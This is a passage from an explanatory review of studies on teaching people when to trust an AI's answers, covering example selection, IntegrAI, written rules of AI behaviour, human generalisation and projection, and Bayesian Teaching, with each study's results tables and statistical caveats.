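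Everyone then answered 15 new questions, seven that the AI would get right and eight that it would get wrong. For each question, they could mark an answer in the passage or press a button to let the AI answer. The two taught groups couldn't see the AI's answer before deciding, but the lessons they had written stayed on the screen. The untaught group could see the AI's answer.

The score is F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

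| | Taught with the greedy method | Taught with LIME | Untaught, but saw the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they gave to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Score on questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Share of questions they gave to the AI | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

The overall scores of the first and last groups are practically equal, since each has a margin of error of 3.4 points. They could have differed much more, because people who averaged 60 on the questions they answered themselves would have scored about 79 overall if they had given the AI exactly the seven questions it could answer.

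The AI on its own scored 46.7, which is seven out of 15, so its wrong answers earned nothing. We can therefore work out from the table which questions people gave it. The group taught with the greedy method handed over about 60% of the questions the AI would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong, compared with 61% and 39% for the untaught group. The taught group thus relied on more wrong answers, about four per person compared with three.

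### Why the comparison is hard to read

The untaught group could see the AI's answers, so they could check each one against the passage and reject it if it made no sense. The taught groups had only their lessons to go on. Mozannar and colleagues hid the answers from the taught groups to isolate the effect of teaching, because each visible answer would have given people further information about the AI. But the untaught group still got that information. Teaching may have made up for the missing answers, in which case teaching helped even though the groups tied. To find out, researchers would need an untaught group that can't see the answers either.

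Most real users see the AI's answer, but the experiment had no taught group that saw it, so the results don't show whether teaching adds anything for them.

The visible answers also affect the other rows of the table. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that untaught people pressed the AI's button when its answer agreed with their own, because that took less effort than marking the same answer in the passage. This habit raises the score on questions they gave to the AI, and it should lower the score on questions they answered themselves, since it removes many of the easy ones. The taught group scored a statistically significant ten points higher on the questions it answered itself, but this is therefore weak evidence that these people knew better when to trust themselves.

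The comparison with LIME doesn't have this problem, because both groups took the test under the same conditions. The greedy method led by 5.3 points, a little more than twice the standard error that the reported margins imply. However, the groups differed in how the program selected examples and in whether they saw contrasting pairs or typical words, and any of these three differences could have produced the lead.

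### Who drew the right lesson

The correct lesson from each example had the form "the AI is good (or bad) at this topic". Mozannar and colleagues read each person's lessons without looking at the test scores. They found that 25 of the 50 people taught with the greedy method had drawn the correct lessons, compared with 14 of the 50 taught with LIME. The difference was statistically significant.

Of the other 25 people in the first group, 11 wrote lessons that the researchers couldn't understand. The remaining 14 wrote about the type of question or answer, or made the topic too broad or too narrow. One error was to conclude that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians. In the learner model, this is too large a radius. People who wrote about question types made a different error. They grouped cases by a feature that hardly affected the teacher's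 similarity measure, which was based on topic.

| Taught with the greedy method | Right lessons (25 people) | Other lessons (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Score on questions they gave to the AI | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Score on questions they answered themselves | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Share of questions they gave to the AI | 53.3% | 58.9% |

People who drew the right lessons scored nine points higher overall. Successful teaching may not be the cause, because people were not randomly assigned to draw the right lessons. Careful readers would both write better lessons and find more answers in the passages, even if the lessons were useless.

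The table supports this suspicion, because most of the lead comes from questions that people answered themselves. If the group with the correct lessons had scored only 60.6 on those, like the others, its overall score would have been about 57, and about three points of the lead would remain. The lessons may also have helped people keep for themselves the questions they could answer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the correct lessons to a random half of the participants.

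Even people who had written the right lessons often didn't follow them. They gave the AI about 47% of the questions on topics where it always failed, compared with 55% for everyone else. The lessons were on the screen, so forgetting can't explain this. Some people may not have recognised a question's topic, and others may have used the AI to avoid reading a difficult passage. The learner model doesn't account for either possibility, because its learner always decides a case by the examples that apply to it.

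### Learner models fitted to people

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment directly. The experiment also did not test the learner model, because Mozannar and colleagues assumed the local votes and the radius and measured only test scores.

Later research is more direct and fits a model to people's decisions. *Learning to Trust* (2026) does this for people deciding whether to rely on an AI that reports its confidence. The model estimates the person's belief about how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy, and updates that estimate after every trial. It correctly predicted 75% of people's decisions, compared with 50% for guessing.

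The fitted model also estimates people's prior reliance rules. On average, participants started with the belief that higher confidence meant higher accuracy, but they differed widely: their sensitivity to confidence had a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.8. A designer who assumes one prior rule for all users, such as "ignore the AI below 50% confidence", will be wrong about many of them. These participants learned from a run of trials, so it is unclear whether the same model would predict what people learn from a few chosen examples.

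*CoAX* (2026) keeps the learner who compares cases but adds forgetting, in a model of how users understand an AI's explanations. The activation of a remembered example falls with the time Δt since the person stored it:

A = −λ · ln(Δt)

The person can recall the example only while A is at least ρ, the retrieval threshold. They then weight each example they can recall by its similarity to the new case, as in the exemplar model. With the made-up values λ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the person can recall an example for 7.4 steps. Someone who saw nine examples, one per step, could no longer recall the first two by the first test question.

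Greedy selection picks the most valuable example first. If the designer also shows the examples in that order, a learner who forgets would lose the most valuable one first. Mozannar and colleagues assume a learner who never forgets, so the order makes no difference in their model. In their experiment, the written lessons protected people from forgetting, and real users would need a similar reminder.

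### Whether an AI's failures form regions at all

The simulated AI failed on whole topics, while the errors of SAE-large lay in small pockets. A learner who compares cases can only profit from an example if the AI behaves alike on a large enough group of similar cases. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a group of cases is worth teaching:

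coverage = errors in the group / all of the AI's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A lesson with high coverage would warn people about many of the AI's errors, and one with a high error ratio wouldn't lead them to reject many good answers. A lesson about "difficult problems" might have high coverage and still be bad, since the AI may get most of those problems right.

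They applied these measures to MathCAMPS, a set of school mathematics problems sorted by 49 educational standards, each describing a particular skill. They counted a group as worth teaching if the model got at least one in three of its problems wrong (an error ratio of 0.5). For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model released in 2023, five groups qualified and together covered 37.6% of its errors. For OpenAI's later GPT-4o, only one group qualified, and it covered 11.2% of the errors, so a user who learned that weakness perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of the model's errors.

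Better models may well leave less to teach in this form, though two models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4o's other errors may form groups that the standards don't capture. The one-in-three threshold would have to be lower where errors are dangerous, as Stringham and colleagues point out for medical diagnosis.

### Knowing when an AI fails, and doing better as a result

Stringham and colleagues also question whether team accuracy is the right test of teaching. A person may recognise that the AI will probably fail on a question and still get it wrong, because they don't know the answer either. In their own study, the researchers therefore measured only whether people would use the AI.

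Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, decided whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then learned written descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and decided again on the same questions. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009). The descriptions came from the 2023 onboarding study by Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, in which teaching had not raised the accuracy of people working with this model.

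The improvement is less certain than the p-value suggests, because the study had no untaught group and people may decide differently the second time they see a question. However, according to Mozannar and colleagues, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had a similar result in 2018, when seven handpicked examples helped crowd workers detect the failures of an AI that answered questions about images.

People can anticipate an AI's failures and still make poor decisions about when to rely on it. On the very hard exam questions Xu and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini was usually wrong but still the better source for lay participants. Someone who has learned only that an AI is bad at such questions may stop using it and do worse. The measure Stringham and colleagues propose can show whether people have learned about the AI, but not whether they make better decisions.

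Their results by subject show that people can also apply a written lesson too broadly. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose in ten subjects and fell in four. On questions about moral scenarios, it dropped from 64% to 12%. Stringham and colleagues think people matched some questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply, much as the HotpotQA participants had applied a lesson about musicians to people in general.

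## Adding a written rule to the examples

Suppose an assistant misses a traffic light in a photo of a tunnel, taken at rush hour from behind a lorry. A user could conclude that the assistant fails in tunnels, in heavy traffic or behind large vehicles. The example doesn't show which conclusion is right or exactly where the failures stop. In the HotpotQA experiment, only 25 of the 50 people taught with well-chosen examples drew the right lessons. The teacher could add an example against each wrong conclusion, but the written rule "don't rely on it in tunnels" rules them all out at once.

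A written sentence can replace even more examples when a rule has several conditions. Under the classical theory, it takes four examples to teach people that an assistant is reliable only on sharp, daylit and dry photos. But people still need to see examples to learn what a blur of 0.6 looks like.

### What words and examples each do well

In *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words*, Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers (2019) asked people to teach one another to sort drawings of fish into two types. Each of 101 teachers prepared one lesson in words, one with example fish and one with both. When the drawings varied in more features, teachers used more examples but not more words. When the two types looked more alike, teachers wrote longer explanations but did not use significantly more examples. Most students learned the rule whatever the format, so the results mainly show what teachers thought students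 needed.

The researchers model an explanation as a noisy message. The teacher sends the right rule h, and the student receives some rule h′ with a probability given by

P(h′ received | h sent) ∝ e^(ησ)

Here σ is the correlation between the answers the two rules give, and η measures how much effort the teacher puts into the explanation. Suppose the right rule is to rely on the assistant up to a blur of 0.6, and photos are equally common at every level of blur and brightness. If η is 5, the student is about 150 times as likely to receive the right rule as an unrelated brightness rule, but only 2.7 times as likely to receive it as a blur rule with a cut-off of 0.7.

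In this model, a written rule can show users which feature matters, but it is poor at showing them where the boundary is. Borderline examples are better for that, provided users know which feature to look at. Photos at 0.59 and 0.61 teach little to a user who may be looking at brightness, but they should work well once the user has read that only blur matters.

*Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023), a news item from the Santa Fe Institute, describes a later study led by Moskvichev. Words and examples worked equally well when teachers could produce as much material as they liked, and using both worked best. When teachers could produce much less, words were more reliable.

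Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, found no such advantage for the combination on a harder task. Their participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones written by people who had only imagined a stay. A simple program could do this with 86% accuracy, and the researchers used it to build tutorials. They assigned 80 people to each of six groups:

- written guidelines, for example that invented reviews contain more superlatives and fewer details about the room
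- ten random reviews, with the words that most influenced the program in colour
- ten reviews that together covered as many important words as possible
- ten reviews in which important words came back after a gap
- the guidelines together with the reviews from the previous group
- no training

People classified about 60% of new reviews correctly after any of the five tutorials. They did better than people with no training, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and the random reviews. The tutorials did not differ significantly from one another. Lai and colleagues had predicted that examples would beat guidelines, that selected examples would beat random ones, and that the combination would do best. The results supported none of these predictions. Participants liked the combination most, and about 90% of those who received it called it useful, so ratings are a poor guide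 to which tutorial teaches best.

The researchers also asked 16 students to think aloud. All eight who had read the guidelines remembered a few and used them. Of the 12 who had seen selected reviews, seven resorted to memorising words such as "Chicago". The program treats the city's name as a sign of an invented review, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. Someone who has only memorised "Chicago" can't apply that pattern to reviews of a hotel in New York.

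This experiment taught people the task itself, which may have been too hard for a short tutorial to make much difference. The researchers could also take their guidelines from published papers, whereas for a new AI system somebody first has to discover the rule.

### How IntegrAI finds a region

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues proposed IntegrAI, a program that looks for regions of the data where people rely on an AI wrongly and describes each region in words.

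The method begins by measuring people's prior reliance rule. For one study, 25 people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photos, first on their own and then with the AI's help. The researchers recorded each time someone pressed a button to use the AI's answer. These records covered 400 photos, and a statistical model used them to estimate what people would do on the rest.

The program then places every photo in an embedding space. It uses CLIP, a neural network that handles both images and text, so a photo of a snowy road lies close to the words "snowy road". A region contains every case that satisfies

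‖w ∘ (e − c)‖ < γ

where e is the case's position (including the AI's answer), c is the centre of the region and γ is its radius. The weights w stretch or shrink each dimension separately, so the region can be narrow in one respect and wide in another. In the 2021 method, which modelled a learner who compares cases, the centre had to be a real case and the measure of similarity was fixed.

Each region gets a verdict, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it". The gain is the number of errors people would avoid by following the verdict instead of their prior rule. If people would get 30 of a region's 100 photos wrong by following their prior rule and 18 wrong by using the AI's answer, the gain is 12.

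The program searches for the region with the largest gain, subject to limits. In one test, a region had to contain between 1% and 20% of all cases, at least 80% of the cases in it had to have the same best decision, and the gain had to be at least 2. The search can get stuck on a mediocre region, so the program starts it from many different points. After finding a region, the program looks for the next one, taking into account the errors it has already corrected. Where regions overlap, the majority verdict applies.

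In simulations with ten regions, people who followed the verdicts would have got 17.8% of road photos wrong, compared with about 19% for three other ways of finding regions. But people may not recognise a region even if it is useful. In another test, the researchers planted regions with simple definitions, such as photos taken at night, and checked whether the program found them. Its agreement with the planted regions was 0.02 for road photos and 0.17 for exam questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

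### Putting a region into words

To describe a region, IntegrAI gives a language model 15 captions from inside it and five from outside, and prompts it to write a sentence that distinguishes the two groups. It then places the sentence in the embedding space and looks for two counterexamples, the case outside the region that is most similar to the sentence and the case inside that is least similar. It adds their captions to the lists and prompts the model for a new sentence.

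Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of photos that show highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned highways, night and several kinds of weather, but not the absence of cars, because captions list only what is present. The program then found a photo outside the region, of a busy city street at night, and one inside it, of a highway on a clear night. After two rounds, the description was "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions". This is closer, but "uncongested" would also fit a highway with three cars on it, which is outside the region.

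The researchers tested the method on sets of photos that each had one object in common. The language model described the apple photos as "fruit" when it had only their captions, but as "apple" when it also had captions from photos outside the set. Over 73 objects, the average similarity between the model's description and the right word rose only from 65.1 to 67.0 on a 100-point scale, and to 68.0 after ten rounds of counterexamples. Each figure has a standard error of about 3, so the improvement may be due to chance.

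### Lessons about blurred traffic lights

In the first user study, each lesson covered one of ten regions. Participants looked for a traffic light in a photo from the region, with the AI's answer on the screen, and then learned whether they and the AI were right. Next they saw the written description, the verdict, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and a gallery of similar photos. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

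Each group had about 50 people, who were then tested on 20 photos.

| | Accuracy | Used the AI's answer | Seconds per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| Comparison lessons | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| IntegrAI lessons and advice during the test | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 |
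| Advice during the test only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 |

People who took the IntegrAI lessons did significantly better than those who had the AI but no lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). No other group that worked with the AI differed significantly from the group without lessons.

The comparison lessons used regions from DOMINO, a program that looks for an AI's errors without considering the person's. They also ended once participants had learned who was right, without showing descriptions or galleries. The study therefore can't separate the effect of better regions from that of written rules. The difference between the two kinds of lesson may also be due to chance, since it is 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.9.

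Little in the descriptions suggests that they caused the improvement. Seven of the ten mention traffic lights, which the user is already trying to find. Another, about city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signs, fits almost any road photo. The galleries, the accuracy figures or the practice with feedback may have helped more.

### Lessons about exam questions

The second study used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects. The AI was GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. People alone got 52.8% right and the AI alone got 72.9%. Together they got 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them.

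Here the descriptions were much clearer. For example, one region covered psychology and neuroscience, and another covered calculations. Yet these descriptions brought no improvement, while the lessons with vague ones did help. The two tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but this is further reason to doubt that the descriptions explain the success with traffic lights.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons failed partly because the AI was much better than the participants. If the AI is better on nearly every topic, "use the AI's answer" is close to the best rule, and there is little left to teach. The researchers had deliberately included five subjects where the AI did much worse than usual, but the participants may have done even worse on them. Comparing the AI with the participants on each subject would show how much room there was for improvement.

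They also point out that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer the question. Those statements could have warned people without any lessons. The evidence for this is a handful of quoted explanations, and the study had no group that saw the answers without the explanations.

Stringham and colleagues suspect that poor descriptions caused the failure. They took subjects in which GPT-3.5 was known to do badly and tested whether different methods could identify them. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), IntegrAI's descriptions scored 2.4 for mathematics and 2.7 for health. The researchers also showed a language model all the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong and asked what the questions had in common. Its descriptions scored 4.5 and 3.5. The test was somewhat unfair to IntegrAI, because it covered only the AI's errors and not cases where people relied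 on the AI wrongly. Poor descriptions also can't fully explain the failure, because the study that succeeded used vague ones too.

Both AI models were superseded long ago, so a list of their weak topics is no longer useful. More general descriptions may stay useful longer. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, took conversations from around 2024 and replaced the chatbot's replies with replies from three current models. Failures became much rarer, but the mix of failure types seemed stable. In most cases, users still gave no sign of a problem, so people may not learn these weaknesses just by using the AI.

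### Letting the computer apply the rule

A user with a written rule still has to remember it and notice when it applies. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) removed both problems by showing a note only on the cases it applied to. They recruited 225 people for three tasks and gave some of them answers from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one group of cases where it was weak and one of five in another.

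The notes helped with one group of birds, two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw the AI's answers without a note did worse on these than people who had no AI, and the note prevented this. In a task with fake hotel reviews, the notes made no significant difference on the reviews where they appeared. For reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the note said that the AI was right only 20% of the time. There were two possible answers, so people who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what to do with the warning.

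In two of the three tasks, people with the AI and the notes did significantly better overall than people without AI. They did not do significantly better in any task than people who had the AI without notes. IntegrAI's advice during the test, which also matched rules to cases automatically, brought no clear benefit either. People therefore need more than the knowledge that a rule applies.

### Whether teacher and learner mean the same cases

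Without such a system, the effect of a written rule depends on how the reader understands its words. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) studied this in *Show or Tell?* with a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes worth different numbers of points. After each round, a teacher who knew the values either sent the learner written messages or demonstrated how to play. Some teachers could see the same colours and shapes as the learner, while others saw only how much each object was worth.

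| Average score in the game | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Learners without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages didn't help when the teacher couldn't see the features that the learner had to use. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see those features. But messages could convey more precise lessons when both players saw the same features, and only learners in that group gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape.

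A designer who uses IntegrAI is like the teachers who saw only values. The program finds its regions in an embedding space that users can't see, and the language model has to translate them into visible features. The comparison is loose, because the teachers demonstrated a whole game instead of showing labelled cases, but it suggests keeping some examples even when a rule seems clear.

People in the study by Stringham and colleagues had the same difficulty with written descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses. Some test questions matched none of the descriptions, and participants recognised this only 63% of the time. They became worse at anticipating failures on moral scenarios, probably because they counted these questions as sociology, which a description listed as a strength. The study had no group that learned from examples alone, so it doesn't show whether examples would have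 prevented the mistake.

In the classical theory, both an example and a sentence remove rules from the version space. The rules a sentence removes depend on how the reader interprets it. If the teacher counts underpasses as tunnels and the user doesn't, a user told "don't rely on it in tunnels" will still rely on the assistant in underpasses. A photo of an underpass labeled with the right verdict would correct this. A sentence can replace many examples only if the reader applies it to the same cases as the teacher. The teacher can check this by asking the reader to sort a few cases near the edge of the region.

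## What people assume an AI's answers say about its other answers

Asking users to sort a few cases shows how broadly they apply a lesson. Every method for choosing examples must assume something about this, because a lesson helps only if users apply it to the right cases. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure it by studying what they call the human generalisation function, which gives a person's belief about how an AI will answer one question after seeing how it answered another.

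### A survey of 18,972 generalisations

They write the function as b(x | x′, f), the belief that language model f will answer question x correctly, given its answer to question x′. The belief before any example is b(x | f), so the effect of the example is

Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Online participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any models. Its questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models, covering subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

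In a pilot with random pairs of questions, people usually did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses so far and used it to find pairs more likely to change people's estimates. After eight rounds, they had 18,972 responses.

The researchers tested how well BERT could predict whether most people would change their estimate on 492 new pairs. Its AUC was 0.81, meaning it ranked a pair that changed minds above one that didn't 81% of the time. Guessing would give 0.50. Predictions based only on whether the answer people saw was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. So people generalise in patterns that a teacher could learn from data. However, the test was fairly easy because the researchers had drawn the pairs from the two extremes of BERT's own ranking. It also covered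 only whether beliefs changed, not by how much.

The survey partly supports the learner model of Mozannar and colleagues (2021), in which an example has no effect beyond a certain radius. But a wrong answer seems to affect people's expectations about a wider range of questions than a right one does. Over 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. If a model correctly answers a simple question about colour, people probably won't change their view of how well it would answer one about advanced chemistry, but they are more likely to if it gets the simple question wrong. Similarity can't explain this difference, because the two questions are equally similar in both cases.

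### When the stronger model does worse

Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Users of the arithmetic model soon give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. Users of the more capable model may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they ask it all three kinds of question equally often, it will get a third of them wrong.

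To look for this effect in real models, the researchers used BERT to simulate people's beliefs about eight language models. They scored each belief b by

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and α sets the weight of wrong answers. They then divided the total by the highest total possible. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever they are more than 50% sure of it, and an α of 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure. Four of the models scored as follows:

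| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models for the least cautious user and last for the most cautious one. Alpaca, a much smaller model, showed the reverse. People see more successes from a strong model and generalise from them, so they also expect it to succeed on questions where it fails.

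The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. In the last column, GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013, on 500 sampled pairs of questions. At that setting the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and it shows that simulated users gave both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those correctly. The score is also divided by the highest possible total, so a model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. A cautious user of GPT-4 could therefore be slightly more overconfident about each error and still see far fewer errors.

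### Expecting an AI to find the same things hard

The colour and chemistry example suggests that people judge an AI by how hard a question would be for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. In their model, a user sums up an AI's performance in a subject as a single number, its ability, and estimates how hard each task is for it by

perceived difficulty = λ · difficulty for people + (1 − λ) · true difficulty for the AI

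where λ runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for full projection.

Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one would get 99% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, and a weak one 80% and 20%. One answer then changes the user's belief as follows:

| What the user sees | Belief that the AI is strong |
|---|---|
| Failure on an easy question | 5% |
| Failure on a hard question | 27% |
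| Success on an easy question | 55% |
| Success on a hard question | 78% |

Failing an easy question and answering a hard one correctly are the most informative results, because they best separate strong performers from weak ones. This reasoning is sound for a student, but it misleads when the AI finds different questions hard than people do.

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of online participants who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, while the average participant solved 67%. ChatGPT's failure rate was about one in five on both the problems people found easy and those they found hard.

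They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point increase in the percentage of people who would fail a problem, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of success by 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although its real accuracy hardly varied. Participants had to solve each problem before predicting, which may have drawn extra attention to its difficulty.

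The smaller slope for ChatGPT doesn't prove that people project less onto an AI than onto one another. Participants expected more of ChatGPT overall, and in the group asked about people, the 10% who thought most highly of them had a slope of 3.5 points, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT.

In another part of the experiment, participants saw one of ChatGPT's answers and revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. Based on the fitted slopes, a success on a hard problem raised that prediction about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both differences are in the direction the model predicts.

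### All or nothing

A user who assumes an AI has a single overall ability cannot learn that it is good at hard problems and poor at easy ones. If the user in the example sees the AI fail an easy question and answer a hard one correctly, their belief that the AI is strong falls to 15%, and they give it only a 27% chance of getting the next hard question right. In the classical theory's terms, this user's hypothesis class does not include the truth, so no set of correct examples can teach it.

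Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a user who projects fully never settles on using the AI for just one kind of task. Once the AI outperforms people on hard problems, the user infers that it is also better at easy ones.

They tested this with 117 participants and two kinds of problem. The AI was right 66% of the time on both kinds, while people were right 78% of the time on grade-school problems and 23% on high-school problems. For each of 60 problems, participants chose either a person or the AI to solve it and saw whether their choice succeeded. At the end they chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones, which would give an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything.

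One group saw an AI named Morgan, with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group saw an AI presented as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% of people gave everything to the AI and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. The way a designer presents an AI may therefore change how far people generalise, even before they see any examples.

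The drop in overuse is better established than the rise in good choices. When Dreyfuss and Raux first ran the experiment, with 309 people, the black box also reduced overuse but did not lead to more of the best choices. They suspected that participants hadn't realised which problems people find hard, so they added the school levels and recruited the 117. The rise in good choices appeared only in this smaller sample (p = 0.046).

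### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of vetted answers, using a measure of textual similarity that differs somewhat from people's, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or might get an answer about brands of baby food.

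The researchers showed five real exchanges with a chatbot, Dewey, to 905 people who were parents or expecting a child. The first three answers were useful and the same for everyone. The last two were useless. One group saw misunderstandings that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable, and the other group saw unreasonable ones. Participants' confidence in Dewey fell 80% further after the unreasonable mistakes. When offered a link to either Dewey or a list of articles, 39% of the group that saw unreasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Only about 6 and 15 people, respectively, used it within three weeks, so the evidence on actual use is limited.

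Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the difference came from which failures they saw. A designer who picks the strangest failures for a lesson may drive users away from an assistant that usually helps them.

### How a Bayesian teacher scores examples

People also assume an AI will give the same answers they would. If they see a barn in a photo, they expect the AI to report one too. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tried to correct this with examples in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. A Bayesian teacher calculates how each possible set of examples would change the learner's belief and favours the sets that bring that belief closest to the truth.

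The AI was ResNet-50, an image classifier. Participants saw a photo and two labels and had to say which label the AI had chosen. To help them, the teacher could show two example photos of each label. The model of the learner compares the photo with both pairs:

P(AI's label | examples) = F / (F + G)

Here F is how well the photo fits the examples of the label the AI chose, and G is how well it fits the examples of the other label. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, give the teacher's rule in general form:

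P(teacher shows D) ∝ P(learner reaches the target | D) · P(D)

where P(D) expresses any advance preference, for example for small sets. The set with the highest probability is the one that minimises −log P(target | D) − log P(D). This is Zhu's balance of loss and effort again, with −log P(D) as the effort.

Suppose the AI has labelled a photo of a barn "flagpole", and the teacher has three sets to choose from and starts with no preference among them. The numbers are made up.

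| Set | Fit to flagpole examples | Fit to barn examples | Learner's belief in "flagpole" | Chance that the teacher shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% | 14% |

In the experiment, Yang and colleagues counted a set as helpful only if it raised the simulated learner's belief above 80%, so they would have rejected all three sets and kept searching.

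This simulated learner starts with no opinion about what the AI will say, but a person who can see the barn may start 90% sure that it will say "barn". Set 1 triples the odds of "flagpole" over "barn", which raises the person's belief in "flagpole" from 10% to only 25%. To raise that belief above 50%, the teacher would need a set that raises the simulated learner's above 90%.

A later model includes this starting belief. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, studied people who saw heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the AI. They assume that

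P(label | heat map) ∝ P(label) · e^(λs)

where P(label) is what people expect of the AI before any explanation and s is the similarity between the AI's heat map and the region people would mark themselves to justify that label. Here λ sets how strongly similarity counts. The researchers measured the expectations in one group and collected the marked regions from another. With λ as its only adjustable number, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with participants' answers across 89 images. It did worse when the researchers replaced its similarity measure with a cruder comparison, pixel by pixel.

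### Predicting an AI's mistakes

In the experiment with ResNet-50, each participant judged 150 images, 100 of which the AI had mislabelled. The table shows how often participants predicted the AI's label, comparing 76 who had no explanations with 66 who saw helpful examples and heat maps.

| | No explanation | Examples and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
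| All images | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the AI would agree with them. The explanations weakened this assumption, which made people better at predicting the AI's answers when it was wrong and worse when it was right. They still predicted most of its errors wrongly.

Whether the explanations help overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people's success rates stayed the same, the explanations would improve their predictions only for an AI that is wrong on more than about 36% of images. For an AI that is wrong on 10%, they would lower the share of correct predictions from 80% to 75%. The explanations might still be worthwhile if overlooking an error does much more harm than doubting a correct answer.

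Across all 631 participants, people who saw heat maps predicted the AI's errors better, and its correct answers worse, than people who didn't. Seeing examples made no significant difference to either compared with seeing none. Among people who saw examples, those given helpful sets predicted the AI's correct answers better than those given randomly chosen sets, but there was no significant difference in how well they predicted its errors (p = 0.08).

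The missing starting belief may be part of the reason. The examples support the same label as the person's own view when the AI is right, but have to overcome that view when the AI is wrong. Still, many of the helpful sets brought the simulated learner close to 100%, which should have changed even a firm opinion. The model was probably also wrong about which images look alike to people.

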